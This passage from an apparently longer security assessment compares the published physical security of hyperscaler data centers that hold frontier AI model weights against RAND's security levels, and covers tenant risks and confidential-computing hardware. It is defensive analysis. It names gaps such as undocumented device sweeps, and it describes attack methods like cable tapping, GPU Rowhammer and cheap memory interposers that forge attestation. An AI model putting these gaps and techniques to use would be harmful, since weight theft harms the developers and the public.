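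The third layer is the building itself, where people pass several checkpoints and need a badge and an iris scan. In *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, Wong (2020), a Google employee, described the doors on her first visit. At some, she had to swipe a badge and then step into a "circle lock", a tubular doorway that holds one person, checks the badge and scans the eyes. This prevents people from tailgating, or slipping through behind an authorized person. At other doors and gates, each person or vehicle must wait for the door to close before badging in, and the system alerts guards if a door stays open too long. A badge opens only the layers that its holder's job requires.

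Trucks come in through a loading dock that is also part of the third layer. Staff must approve each delivery, a guard must be present, and the dock is physically isolated from the rest of the building. These controls matter because altered equipment could arrive in an ordinary shipment.

The fourth layer is the security operations center, where staff monitor the site at all hours. The fifth is the server floor, which requires several forms of authentication. The sixth is a locked room where staff destroy old storage devices. The operations center and the destruction room aren't barriers between the street and the servers, so an assessor would still need a floor plan to count the locked doors on that route.

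In a 2024 overview of its infrastructure, Google also lists metal detection and laser-based intrusion detection. It doesn't say where the metal detectors are or whether people pass through them on the way out, when they would be most useful against someone carrying a drive.

### What happens if someone reaches the racks

Google also plans for some of these controls to fail. In a separate paper, last updated in May 2024, Google considers an attacker who already has legitimate access to the server floor. The paper covers what it calls the physical-to-logical space, which runs from arm's length of a machine to the software running on it. Google uses three controls there:

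- **Hardening.** Technicians remove or disable exposed ports and lock the remaining ones in firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. In "certain scenarios", Google also puts racks in locked enclosures with alarms.
- **Detection.** Small management computers inside the servers report events such as login attempts, newly inserted devices and opened enclosures.
- **Automatic response.** If the combined signals look dangerous, for example a rack door alarm together with an opened server case, software can stop sensitive services and wipe their data. The network can cut off the rack, and the work can move to other machines or even another data center.

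Google concludes that an attacker who gets to a machine "can't extract any data". This claim is stronger than the design supports, because the response depends on a sensor detecting the intrusion, and an intruder might tap a cable or record radio signals without opening anything. Google publishes no test results, and because it refers only to "certain scenarios", it is unclear whether the racks that run its AI models have locked enclosures.

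An automatic wipe suits model weights fairly well because a large site has many other copies. It is more disruptive during training, when losing one rack can stop the whole run. A saboteur with access to the floor could perhaps set off the alarms.

Google encrypts traffic between workloads but grants exemptions to high-performance workloads whose traffic stays inside the data center's physical security layers. Google doesn't name AI training as one of these workloads, but it is an obvious candidate because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data. Someone who taps the right cable inside the building could read the exempted traffic.

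AWS describes something similar in much less detail. *Data Layer* says that AWS servers can warn employees of attempts to remove data and that a server is automatically disabled in a breach, but it does not explain what counts as a breach.

### Who gets permission to enter

The cloud companies' rules require a work-related reason for entry and limit access to particular areas. At AWS, Microsoft and Oracle, that access also expires.

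An AWS employee applies for data center access with a business justification and names the layer he needs to reach. If a reviewer approves the request, he gets access for a limited time. It expires automatically, and he also loses it if Amazon's personnel system records that he has left. An approved AWS employee must apply on behalf of outside companies. Staff who visit routinely can have standing access, but AWS's *Perimeter Layer* explains that an area access manager regularly reviews the lists. Anyone who no longer has an ongoing need must use the visitor process.

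Microsoft publishes the fullest account of this kind. Its Datacenter Management team approves requests through a ticketing system. Microsoft also describes how it handles physical keys, which the other companies mostly leave out. A security officer needs a PIN and a badge to open the key cabinet, and staff audit the keys every day. If someone loses a key, Microsoft may change the locks on a single rack or throughout the facility.

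The companies differ more in how they check people and what they record. A dash means the company gives no detail in these accounts.

| | Google | AWS | Microsoft | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity checks | Badge and iris scan for the building, several factors for the server floor | Multi-factor authentication, and a badge to leave the server room | Two factors with biometrics, and a second check for highly sensitive areas | Two factors for server rooms |
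| Metal detection | Yes, but location and direction unspecified | – | Full body, entering and leaving the server floor | – |
| Visitors' escorts | – | Authorized staff | A full-time employee or approved substitute | Oracle personnel |
| Review of access lists | – | Regular | Quarterly | Periodic |
| Video retention | – | As law and compliance rules require | At least 90 days, unless local law differs | 30 to 90 days |

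Oracle's retention period and escort rule come from its *Physical and Environmental Security*, which covers the company's facilities in general. How long a site keeps video matters because a hidden device can go unnoticed for a long time. If guards found one four months after someone planted it, a site that keeps video for 90 days would no longer have the recording.

Visitors to Microsoft's data centers sign a nondisclosure agreement, show identification and wear a badge marked "Escort Only" that opens no doors. A supervisor in the control room watches them on camera. If a visitor takes the badge home, it expires within 24 hours. These rules make it hard to pose as a client, but they offer less protection against a contractor who works at the site every week. Microsoft issues badges to approved contractors as well as employees, and access can be permanent. AWS requires escorts for people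 with visitor badges, so some regular contractors can presumably move around their permitted areas alone.

Microsoft also prohibits anyone inside its data centers from logging in to the systems and customer data behind Microsoft 365, its office software. It uses separate teams for physical and software operations. A technician may therefore be able to touch a server without having an account on it. Microsoft states the login ban only for Microsoft 365, so an assessor would have to ask whether it also covers servers that run AI models.

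### How the companies screen staff and devices

Oracle is the most specific about hiring. It screens all employees before they start, including their criminal records and previous jobs, as far as local law permits. This may not cover staff at the partners that build or run some of its data centers. Microsoft describes "rigorous" training and background checks for its security officers. AWS lists "an in-depth screening process" among the ways it limits access but doesn't explain what the process involves.

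Microsoft's full-body metal screening is the strongest exit control in any of the accounts. A metal detector can catch a solid-state drive in a pocket, but it is less likely to detect a memory card the size of a fingernail. The screening's effectiveness also depends on what people may carry. Microsoft says in one document that only approved devices can reach the server floor. In another, it appears to let visitors bring phones and laptops into its server rooms if they use them only for emergency calls and notes. It bans taking photographs and plugging phones into equipment, but enforcement depends on someone noticing a violation. The two statements are compatible if "approved" includes ordinary phones, but that would make the rule much weaker than it sounds.

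AWS sounds an alarm if someone leaves a server room without badging out. This helps establish who was inside and when, but not what they took with them.

The accounts also contain little about the rooms that hold power and cooling equipment, which a saboteur might prefer to the server floor. Fortune (2015) described three perimeters around Amazon data centers. The first was a fence that was either crash-rated or backed by concrete barriers. The second enclosed chillers, switchboards and sometimes generators, and only the engineers who serviced this equipment could enter, with a badge and a PIN. AWS now says only that its perimeter features depend on the location.

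Meta publishes the least detail of the five companies, probably because it has fewer cloud customers to reassure. Meta (2026) says that physical security "might include" cameras, fire suppression and access controls. In a contract for business users of its headsets, Meta commits to measures including ID cards, logs of all physical access, cameras at critical entry points and background checks. The contract doesn't show what protects Prometheus, Meta's large AI campus.

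### What happens to old drives

RAND counts discarded drives as a way to get direct access to weights, and all the companies have rules for handling them. Google puts a barcode on every hard drive and scans it from installation to retirement. When a drive fails a performance test, staff overwrite its contents with zeros. If the overwrite fails, they lock the drive away until they can destroy it.

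Google has a "crusher room" for drives, but according to its 2024 overview, an encrypted drive may leave the company's custody intact after cleaning and two independent verifications. Staff shred drives on site if they fail this process.

AWS does not let storage devices leave a data center until staff have destroyed or sanitized them by the methods in NIST 800-88, a US government guide to erasing data. Those methods range from overwriting a drive to destroying it, so citing the guide does not show which one AWS uses on a given drive. Microsoft follows the same guide and requires two operations staff to supervise any media leaving the secure area. Microsoft hires outside companies to transport and destroy equipment, but some equipment has to be destroyed on site, depending on its classification.

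Oracle documents the strictest rule. Storage media with customer data may not leave the hall where they were used. Each hall has a locked bin, and the drives stay there until they are degaussed and shredded. Degaussing uses a strong magnetic field to erase magnetic disks but doesn't erase solid-state drives, so of the two steps only shredding destroys the data on those. Oracle doesn't say where the drives are shredded or who shreds them.

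Operators have good reasons to reuse many of the other parts in a server. Microsoft's *Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program* (2025) describes centers on its data-center campuses that sort retired equipment. Microsoft reused more than 3.2 million components in its 2024 financial year, some in its own servers, and sells others to the highest bidder among approved buyers. Microsoft says that security and privacy rules determine how staff dispose of each item, but it does not say whether it ever sells drives that once held customer data. A developer renting from Microsoft could ask for a contract requiring that every drive that held its weights be destroyed.

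### Buildings that belong to someone else

Hyperscalers also put machines in buildings that other companies run, and their accounts of physical security differ most for these sites. Google's account is the most reassuring, because Google installs its own biometric readers, cameras and metal detectors there, independent of the operator's security. Someone who bribed the operator's guards would still have to get past Google's equipment.

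Microsoft says Azure runs in "Microsoft and third-party managed datacenters", but its blog post on physical security describes layers of protection only for data centers "managed by Microsoft". The fences, biometric checks and metal detectors might therefore be missing or different at third-party sites. In text that the software company SymphonyAI reproduces for its own customers, Microsoft does say that the hosting provider's staff at such sites have no physical access to Azure's rooms and cages.

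Oracle's practice matters for OpenAI's campus at Abilene, where Oracle owns the hardware. Oracle says its data centers, which it builds both itself and with partners, can withstand a strike by a light vehicle. Google's barrier is meant to stop a much heavier vehicle. All Oracle sites have guards, but the layers between the entrance and the server rooms vary with the building and the risk. Around the racks, Oracle requires floor-to-ceiling barriers that extend below a raised floor and above the ceiling tiles, so nobody can crawl under or over them.

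Oracle judges the security of its data-center suppliers by their ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 audit reports. It does not mention doing its own inspections of the buildings. Most of the requirements it lists for suppliers, such as backup generators, temperature monitoring and fire suppression, are about keeping the machines running, though staff must also know how to respond to security events.

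Responsibilities differ again in an Oracle Dedicated Region, where Oracle installs its cloud in a data center the customer chooses. According to Oracle's *Dedicated Region Security*, the customer is responsible for visitor controls, cameras and intrusion detection, while Oracle's equipment sits in a caged area. A developer with its own building could use a similar arrangement to keep control of physical access while another company supplies the hardware.

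AWS does not distinguish between owned and leased buildings in its descriptions of data-center controls. Meta mentions 32 data centers that it owns and operates but does not mention the security of those it leases.

### What customers can't find out

In these accounts, no company gives the number of guards at a site, says whether they are armed, or states how quickly they must respond to an alarm. Microsoft says that a supervisor handles alarms around the clock, and AWS and Oracle have operations centers that monitor sites remotely, but operators there still have to send someone. It is also often unclear who employs the guards.

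The companies also don't describe any searches for bugs or unauthorized hardware, though Microsoft's guards carry out "periodic inspections" on foot and AWS names network tapping as a risk. None mentions shielding against leaked signals. Ordinary customers rarely ask for these measures, so the companies have little commercial reason to advertise them.

The absence of these measures from public documents is only weak evidence that they don't exist, since AWS keeps even its data-center locations confidential. AWS also refuses customers' requests for tours because its buildings host several customers, and it offers them reports by outside auditors instead. That reason doesn't apply to a single-tenant campus such as New Carlisle, so a developer in Anthropic's position shouldn't accept auditors' reports in place of a tour.

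### What operators spend on physical security

The operators don't say what their physical security costs. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a paper for the Security Industry Association, a suppliers' trade group, puts it at roughly 5% or less of the build budget at many data centers, and sometimes below 1% for major companies building at scale. An older rule of thumb was 1 to 1.5%.

For every $1 billion spent on construction, 5% would be $50 million and 1% would be $10 million. Dunton's illustrative budget covers land, the building, power, cooling, fire suppression and fitting out, but not servers. The share would be much smaller if measured against the full cost of an AI campus, including its chips. Guards' wages are extra because they are an operating cost.

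These figures are rough. Dunton draws on the views of operators, installers and manufacturers but does not describe a survey. The association's members sell security equipment, so they benefit if operators think they spend too little on security. A low percentage also doesn't prove that a very large site has weak security, because a fence around twice as many servers doesn't cost twice as much.

Dunton's examples of poor installation are more worrying than the percentages. Builders mount cameras 18 feet up and expect them to recognize faces, and operators discover missing parts of a system after the warranty has expired. Such mistakes are more serious because operators want to rely less on guards and more on cameras and software.

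The risk is probably greatest while a campus is still growing. Companies now open one hall while construction continues next door, which puts running servers close to construction workers who change often. Dunton reports that perimeter security is sometimes not working when a data center goes live, so owners have to rely on temporary measures. An AI campus that opens in stages could therefore receive its first model weights before its fence sensors work.

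## Comparing requirements with practice, control by control

After choosing an attacker to defend against, reading the requirements and collecting the operator's documents, the assessor compares the documents with the requirements. This works best one control at a time, because a strong control, such as a perimeter fence, can distract from a missing one, such as searches for hidden devices. For each control, the assessor records the requirement, what the operator publishes about it and a verdict.

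### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | Meaning | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documented | Published practice meets the requirement. | Ask for records that show it happening. |
| Partly documented | Published practice meets it for some people, routes or times. | Ask about the rest. |
| Not documented | The public pages do not mention it. | Ask the operator, and do not assume it is absent. |
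| Incompatible | Published practice, or the way the site works, contradicts the requirement. | Change the contract, the room or the site. |

A verdict of "not documented" does not prove that a measure is missing, because operators have good reasons to keep some measures private. The verdict is stronger evidence of absence for measures that the operator would be likely to publish if it had them.

An assessor should worry more when an operator's public pages omit a common control than when they omit an unusual one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that an operator searches for hidden devices every month. Few customers ask about these searches, so an operator that does them might have only a 30% chance of mentioning them. If its public pages don't mention them, the assessor's estimate falls only slightly, to about 15%. Most commercial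 customers want visitor logs, so the assessor might start at 90% and expect nine in ten operators with logs to mention them. If the pages don't mention logs, the estimate falls to under 50%.

The assessor should also note which buildings each statement covers. Microsoft's best-documented controls, for example, apply to data centers it manages, so the assessor can't credit them to a site that someone else runs.

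### Thirteen controls in a standard cloud region

Entrances are an example of how the comparison works. RAND's SL3 requires two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* states that authorized staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice before they reach a data center floor. This probably means the normal route has two barriers, but the statement doesn't cover emergency exits or the loading dock. The control is therefore "partly documented", and the next step is to ask for a floor plan.

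The table applies the same method to a standard cloud region, where a hyperscaler runs the building and rents out machines through its ordinary service. It combines public accounts from Google, AWS, Microsoft and Oracle and generally uses the strongest one for each control, so any single operator would probably do worse. The level in brackets is the one at which RAND sets the requirement.

| Control | Requirement | Published practice | Verdict |
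| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barriers on each route | Two on every path (SL3) | Two identity checks before the server floor at AWS | Partly documented |
| Guarding | Guards admit only authorized people (SL2) | Patrols at all hours at Google, staffed gates at AWS | Documented |
| Guards' employer | The developer or a high-end security service, not the building's owner (SL3) | Usually unstated | Not documented |
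| Intruder sweeps | About hourly (SL3) | Patrols and periodic inspections, with no interval | Partly documented |
| Device sweeps | About monthly (SL3) | None described | Not documented |
| Entry logs | Every entry, on paper and electronically (SL4) | Visitors sign in and staff use badges | Partly documented |
| Shared machines | None (SL3) | Customers share machines by default | Incompatible |
| Shared rooms | None (SL4) | Customers don't get their own room | Incompatible |
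| Personal devices | Banned in and near the protected area (SL4) | Microsoft appears to let visitors carry phones | Incompatible |
| Entry alone | Nobody works alone (SL5) | Visitors have escorts | Partly documented |
| Staff vetting | Checks on all staff, repeated every six months for those with sensitive access (SL3) | Oracle checks staff before they start | Partly documented |
| Leaking signals | Protection equivalent to a SCIF (SL5) | None described | Not documented |
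| Physical red-teaming | Testers try to get in (SL3) | Outside auditors inspect AWS sites | Partly documented |

For a developer that only wants SL2, guarding is the only row that matters, and the cloud region does well on it. At SL3 the machines fall short of the requirements, and at SL4 the room does too.

### Where the verdicts need judgment

It is hard to judge whether the guards' employer meets RAND's rule, because the rule combines who pays the guards with how good they are. Data centers commonly use third-party security services, according to the Uptime Institute (2023). A hyperscaler's guards may therefore already work for an outside company, as RAND wants, but that company could be a cheap one. AWS refers to "professional security staff" without identifying the employer. It says supervisors watch both officers and visitors on camera, which makes it harder for a bribed guard to let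 someone in. An assessor might reasonably accept a hyperscaler's own well-supervised guards, since RAND allows other ways of reaching the same goal.

The verdict on **shared machines** may be too harsh. The two-terabyte model described earlier needs four whole servers, which would have little capacity left for other customers while it runs. The conflict with SL3 arises before and after the model runs, when the same servers do other customers' work, and in the supporting machines that hold encryption keys or checkpoints. A developer can often fix this by paying for dedicated machines. Those machines may still sit in a shared room, though, and RAND says explicitly that a cloud service without at least a separate room for the developer's hardware falls short of SL4.

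The verdict on **personal devices** depends on whether the approved devices Microsoft allows on its server floor include visitors' phones. If Microsoft bans those phones, its metal screening would make it the strongest of the four companies on this control. Microsoft's answer to this one question could therefore move the verdict from one end of the scale to the other.

"Partly documented" is a generous rating for **entry alone**. The companies document only the easier half of the control, which is escorting visitors. RAND's rule is mainly meant to guard against trusted people, and none of the four companies publishes a rule against a technician working alone on a server.

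The same is true of **red-teaming**. Outside auditors check AWS against more than 2,600 requirements throughout the year. AWS says they may watch camera feeds, observe entrances and hallways, and examine electronic access devices. These audits are useful evidence that staff follow the rules, whereas a red team looks for ways in that the rules overlooked, such as a gap above the ceiling tiles or a receptionist who lets a courier in out of sympathy.

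Entry logging may be stronger than its verdict suggests. AWS says that separate teams run the systems that control access and those that monitor it, so someone who gives himself access can't easily erase the record. A paper logbook is also meant to prevent such erasure. Both teams still work for AWS, so separating them wouldn't stop the kind of theft Habryka worried about, in which the host's own executives give the order.

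Staff vetting has the largest gap between what commercial customers expect and what protection against a state would take, so a hyperscaler could publish vetting practices that fully meet SL3 and still be far from SL5. Thiergart and colleagues propose much stricter vetting than RAND's six-monthly screening. They would interview the most trusted staff and the people who vouch for them, and those staff would have to accept intensive monitoring at work and restrictions after they leave. Even so, they doubt whether private vetting is enough against a state without the government's help.

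### What other tenants add to the risk

The risks differ between cloud regions, where other customers bring in only software, and colocation buildings, where they also bring in people and equipment.

*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that colocation facilities make up more than 90% of public data centers worldwide but only about a fifth of computing capacity. It says companies constantly replace their servers, often using short-term local contractors who do routine maintenance. The colocation operator's locks and cameras wouldn't necessarily stop one of these contractors from tampering with a neighboring rack, because the contractor is allowed to be there.

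A tenant may not know who its neighbors are, since landlords rarely advertise this. Shah and Feldman are especially concerned about Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies compete for the same space. Vacancies have been close to zero for three years, so a developer that asks about its neighbors may lose the space to one that doesn't. Shah and Feldman argue convincingly that neighboring tenants have an opportunity to steal model weights, but they do not cite a case in which one did.

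Software from other customers creates different risks. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe several:

- **Breakout.** Cloud operators separate customers with virtual machines or containers, which are software compartments on the same hardware. An attacker who escapes from one can reach the underlying machine or its memory.
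- **Leftover data.** If the operator doesn't properly clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what remains.
- **Memory tampering.** Reading certain memory cells over and over can flip bits in neighboring cells. Researchers have shown that this "Rowhammer" technique works on graphics chips and can badly reduce a model's accuracy.
- **Attacks through power or heat.** A tenant could use its own machines to disturb the electricity or cooling that everyone shares.

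Data the developer leaves in a chip's memory is the most direct threat to weights. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold up to 4% of a two-terabyte model, which is most of the 5% that RAND's SL4 would allow to leave in a year. An attacker would need many such chips to collect the full model, and would have to be lucky to get them right after the developer. This risk is a good reason for SL3's ban on shared machines, but an attacker would probably find easier methods.

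RAND also cites ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud service itself that made it possible to take over customers' accounts remotely. Exploiting such a flaw doesn't require entering the building, so a separate room wouldn't help.

Sharing a building also makes it harder for a customer to check security, since a break-in test for one customer could expose another's equipment. AWS offers auditors' reports instead of tours, but those auditors follow the rules of a particular certification program and may not have checked for the threats that concern a frontier developer. The developer can't send them back to inspect further.

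Guo and Tomlinson describe the underlying problem as a three-way "trust dilemma" in which tenants want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator wants to protect the site from malicious tenants. A measure that strongly protects one party can worry another. For example, an operator that inspects every program for malicious code would learn a lot about how a developer runs its model.

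### What remains when one developer has the whole site

On a single-tenant campus, no other tenant has technicians walking past the racks or programs running on the chips. The developer still needs a contract clause that lets it inspect the site, because being the only tenant doesn't automatically give it that right.

The dilemma also involves only two sides, because the tenant owns the model. But the operator's side can still include several companies, as at Abilene.

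Contractors are the largest remaining problem, and the size of AI campuses makes it worse. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the densest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. One failure an hour would mean almost 8,800 repairs a year. Not every repair will require a visit to the rack, but each visit gives a technician a legitimate reason to open a machine and exchange a part. If the hardware's owner sends the technician, the visit also breaks SL4's ban on third parties.

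The hardware's owner may also control the baseboard management controllers, small computers inside servers that let administrators remotely restart the servers, change their settings and install firmware. These controllers work independently of the operating system, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker can use them to reach the main system. A developer renting the servers should therefore find out who holds the controllers' passwords and which room those people work in, since that room may need the same protection as the server hall.

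Device sweeps, repeated vetting, shielding and the rule against working alone cost money and slow down repairs however many tenants a site has. Single tenancy makes these controls easier to arrange, but a single-tenant site doesn't necessarily have them.

### Three example sites

The following sites are invented, though each resembles an arrangement that exists.

**The cloud region** is the one in the table above.

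**The leased campus** has only one tenant, a developer. The landlord supplies power, cooling and its own guards, and another company owns and repairs the servers. The landlord's website mentions few security measures other than guards.

**The dedicated room** is in a colocation building with other tenants on both sides. The developer owns the servers and repairs them with its own vetted staff. The developer bans phones, forbids anyone to work alone, records every entry on paper and electronically, and searches the room for hidden devices each month. The landlord's guards protect the building.

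| Control | Cloud region | Leased campus | Dedicated room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barriers on each route | Partly documented | Not documented | Partly documented |
| Guarding | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Guards' employer | Not documented | Incompatible | Incompatible |
| Intruder sweeps | Partly documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Device sweeps | Not documented | Not documented | Partly documented |
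| Entry logs | Partly documented | Not documented | Documented |
| Shared machines | Incompatible | Documented | Documented |
| Shared rooms | Incompatible | Documented | Documented |
| Personal devices | Incompatible | Not documented | Incompatible |
| Entry alone | Partly documented | Not documented | Documented |
| Staff vetting | Partly documented | Not documented | Partly documented |
| Leaking signals | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
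| Physical red-teaming | Partly documented | Not documented | Partly documented |

The leased campus looks worst, with nine controls not documented, mainly because its landlord publishes so little. A week of questions and a site visit could change most of these findings, for better or worse. The only incompatible control concerns who employs the guards, which the developer can fix by hiring a security company, if the landlord agrees. The ban on third parties, which the table leaves out, would be harder to meet.

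In the cloud region, better documentation would improve some verdicts but couldn't change the two that result from sharing space with other customers. A developer that needs SL4 has to ask the hyperscaler for a different product with a dedicated room, or go elsewhere.

The dedicated room has the most documented controls because the developer runs them itself. Its weakness is that the developer doesn't control the space around it. RAND bans digital devices near the protected area as well as inside it, but the developer can't stop a neighbor from leaving a phone or a sensitive radio receiver a few centimeters from the wall. The developer searches its own room for devices, but not the corridor or the landlord's electrical rooms. It can test its own door, but it needs the landlord's permission to test the building's entrance. Renting the rooms on both sides and leaving them empty would help,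 but it would cost more.

Adding up the verdicts would be a poor way to choose among the three options, because a missing document can be resolved with an email, while an incompatible wall may require moving to another site. The leased campus is probably the best starting point for protecting frontier weights against a state-level attacker, even though it has the least evidence in its favor today.

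### Why a certificate does not settle the matter

An operator may answer all these questions by presenting a certificate. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation examined how well the common standards fit AI data centers. The standards it reviewed included NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and AI Risk Management Framework, as well as ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices.

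The foundation attributed the standards' poor fit with AI training partly to network traffic. Ordinary security relies on inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves the site, but training sends extremely large volumes of traffic between machines inside the site, where there are often no inspection points. The standards also lack rules for checkpoints, which allow recovery from a crash but are also portable copies of the model. As a result, developers and operators either treat an AI site like any other data center or improvise their own rules.

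The usual standards cover leaked signals weakly, as the foundation also noted, so an operator that follows them has little reason to consider shielding. This fits the table, where none of the three example sites has any documented shielding.

Oracle relies on two of the surveyed standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, when it assesses landlords. A landlord could therefore pass Oracle's review without any device sweeps or shielded racks.

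SP 800-53 is more flexible than the other frameworks because each organization selects which controls to apply. If an operator says it follows SP 800-53, the assessor should ask whether it selected the controls for vestibules, escorts and leaked signals, three controls that Thiergart and colleagues use.

The foundation analyzed only training sites with a single tenant and a single owner, and it expects other arrangements to be more complicated. Standards fall short even at these sites, which are the simplest case. Few of the campuses that OpenAI and Anthropic use fit this description, because one company often owns the building or the machines and another uses them.

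### NIST's draft leaves out the building

The assumption in Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, is nearly the opposite, that an AI data center serves many tenants. NIST published the draft in July 2026 in response to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides a site into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. It lists threats and suggests remedies such as checking every request, including those from inside the network, keeping detailed logs, and requiring a person to approve critical actions. It also says some high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves, similar to RAND's SL4 limit, but it gives no rate.

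Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff out of the draft, and say that a related initiative will cover them. The draft therefore can't supply a requirement for most rows of the table. It helps mainly with shared machines, where it explains the threats in more detail than RAND does.

NIST is at least considering the missing subjects. The program for its July 2026 workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*, included facility construction and physical and personnel security. The public comment period on SP 800-239 ended on September 25. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts. The firm also notes that the draft treats security in shared sites as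 a joint responsibility, but its measures apply more to operators than to tenants or model owners. That would suit a developer that rents, if the missing volume on buildings takes the same approach.

### The hyperscalers' best reply

Hyperscalers can fairly object that this kind of table undervalues what they do well. They have run large sites for years, with full-time guards, supervisors and outside auditors. They can spread the cost of a good access system over many buildings and learn from a mistake at one site before it happens at another. A developer that opened its own building would have to recruit guards and write procedures from scratch, and would probably be worse at security for some time. A standard cloud region may well be the safer choice against burglars and other ordinary criminals.

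Hyperscale providers also argue that an intruder wouldn't know where to look. Google splits data into pieces, stores copies on many computers in different locations, and gives the pieces random names. A customer couldn't find its own data in the building, and a thief who took a drive would get meaningless fragments. The random names add little protection against a capable attacker, but Google also encrypts the stored data.

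Concealing which servers hold the weights works well for stored files and for a model that occupies a small part of a large site. Suppose a region has 50,000 servers and a model runs on 400 of them. An intruder who opened one at random would have a 0.8% chance of finding part of the model, and would probably set off an alarm before trying many more. The intruder's odds improve if the AI servers have their own hall or look different from the rest, and an insider with access to the scheduling system could look up the right machines.

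The argument also depends on the weights being split into pieces, but a running model needs all of its weights loaded across a small group of machines. On a campus that runs only one developer's model, nearly every rack holds something worth stealing, and anyone can find the campus on a satellite image. Hiding among other customers is therefore an advantage of the standard cloud region that a developer gives up when it moves to its own site.

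## Whether protected hardware can make up for a weaker building

A developer that gives up hiding among other customers might hope that better chips will protect its weights instead. The argument has three premises:

1. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside protected hardware.
2. Nobody can get the decryption key without proving that they are running such hardware.
3. Someone with the hardware in their hands still can't get the weights or the key out of it.

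If all three were true, a thief who reached the racks would gain nothing, and a developer could tolerate a landlord's guards, visiting technicians and perhaps even neighboring tenants. Current hardware encrypts the weights well, but researchers have forged the proof that a machine is protected, and chipmakers don't promise that their products resist a skilled attacker with physical access.

### How the weights reach a protected chip

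Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the operator can't look into. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as separating three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the chipmaker secures it, and the customer controls the data. This separation would suit leased campuses such as Abilene.

An AI server contains ordinary processors (CPUs), often from Intel or AMD, as well as accelerators, and both need protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how this works on two generations of NVIDIA accelerators:

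- **Root of trust.** Each accelerator has an identity key built into the silicon, and it starts only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
- **Isolation from the host.** The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the operator's software never has.
- **Encrypted links.** The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on a shared key and encrypt everything they exchange. The encryption changes with every message, so an eavesdropper can't recognize repeated messages or successfully send an old one again.
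- **Attestation.** The CPU and the accelerator each produce a signed report of what they are and what software they have loaded. The developer checks both reports before trusting the machine.

After these checks, a separate service in an NVIDIA reference design releases the key that decrypts the model. NVIDIA's confidential mode also restricts the baseboard management controller, which a developer may not control on a rented server. The controller can read the accelerator's general health but none of the customer's data. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises up to 98% of normal performance in this mode.

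The weak point is the CPU's memory. The reference design puts the model's key in the confidential virtual machine's memory. This memory is outside the processor, so someone who opens the case can reach the connections between the two. Only the CPU's memory encryption protects the key there.

### From eight chips to 72

A large model needs many accelerators, so the links between them need protection too. On Hopper, the older of the two generations, eight accelerators can work as one protected group, but NVIDIA left the traffic between them unencrypted to improve performance. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, but still for at most eight accelerators per virtual machine. If a model needs four servers, the developer has to protect the traffic between them in some other way.

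The newest generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. The two-terabyte model described earlier would take up about 28 gigabytes on each accelerator, so a complete copy would fit inside one protected rack. VentureBeat reports that the links in the rack can carry 260 terabytes per second, twice as much as those in a Blackwell rack. But checking such a rack is harder than checking one server. NVIDIA listed attesting dozens of chips as a single system among its challenges in the program of the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing.

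NVIDIA's new Confidential Bare Metal product lets AI developers operate and verify dedicated servers they rent in someone else's data center, without having to trust the infrastructure provider. NVIDIA launched it on October 21, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It could reduce what Anthropic has to take on trust at a competitor's site like Colossus 1, but only to the extent that the hardware can withstand attacks by its owners.

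### What the chipmakers exclude

A vendor's threat model lists the attacks a product is meant to stop. For Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA includes "basic physical attacks" but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. It doesn't draw a precise line between basic and sophisticated, but it gives interposers as one example of what it wants to stop. These are small circuit boards that someone inserts into a connection to read or change the signals. NVIDIA aims to stop them both on the link between CPU and accelerator and on the CPU's memory.

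NVIDIA encrypts the first of these connections itself but relies on Intel and AMD to protect the CPU's memory. Both companies say that physical interposers are outside their threat models. A developer that read only NVIDIA's document could therefore wrongly believe that the CPU's memory was protected against interposers.

A weakness in the CPU also affects the accelerator. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, points out that the confidential virtual machine has full privileges to configure the accelerator. Whoever takes over the virtual machine can therefore change the accelerator's settings.

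NVIDIA's product page for Rubin describes what the rack encrypts but not which physical attacks it should withstand. The rack uses NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs, so flaws in Intel's and AMD's processors don't necessarily affect it. A developer should get NVIDIA to state in writing whether Vera's memory encryption is meant to stop an interposer.

### Cheap attacks on a server's memory

In 2025, academics published three attacks that use an interposer between a processor and its memory:

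| Attack | Processors | Cost of equipment | What it achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Intel's third-generation Xeon, and AMD servers | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel's third-generation Xeon | At most $1,000 | Secrets inferred from encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD's Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Forged attestation |

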